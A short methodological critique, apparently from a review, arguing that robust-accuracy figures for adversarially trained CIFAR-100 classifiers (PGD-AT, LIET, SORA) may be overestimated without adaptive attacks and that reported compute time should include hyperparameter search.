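Even AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy by as much as the gaps between methods. Pan and Yao also used CR Attack, which Pan had helped to develop, and it lowered plain PGD-AT's CIFAR-100 accuracy from 21.44% to 20.81%. This 0.63-point drop is more than twice the gap between LIET and averaged PGD-AT on the same dataset. A second general attack is useful, but an adaptive attack would also target each defence's unusual features, such as SORA's random step sizes or the penalties in Pan's loss.

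Reported computing time should include the search for settings as well as the final run. Pan's 1.05 hours covers one run with settings already chosen, while the CIFAR-100 search alone took more than a dozen.
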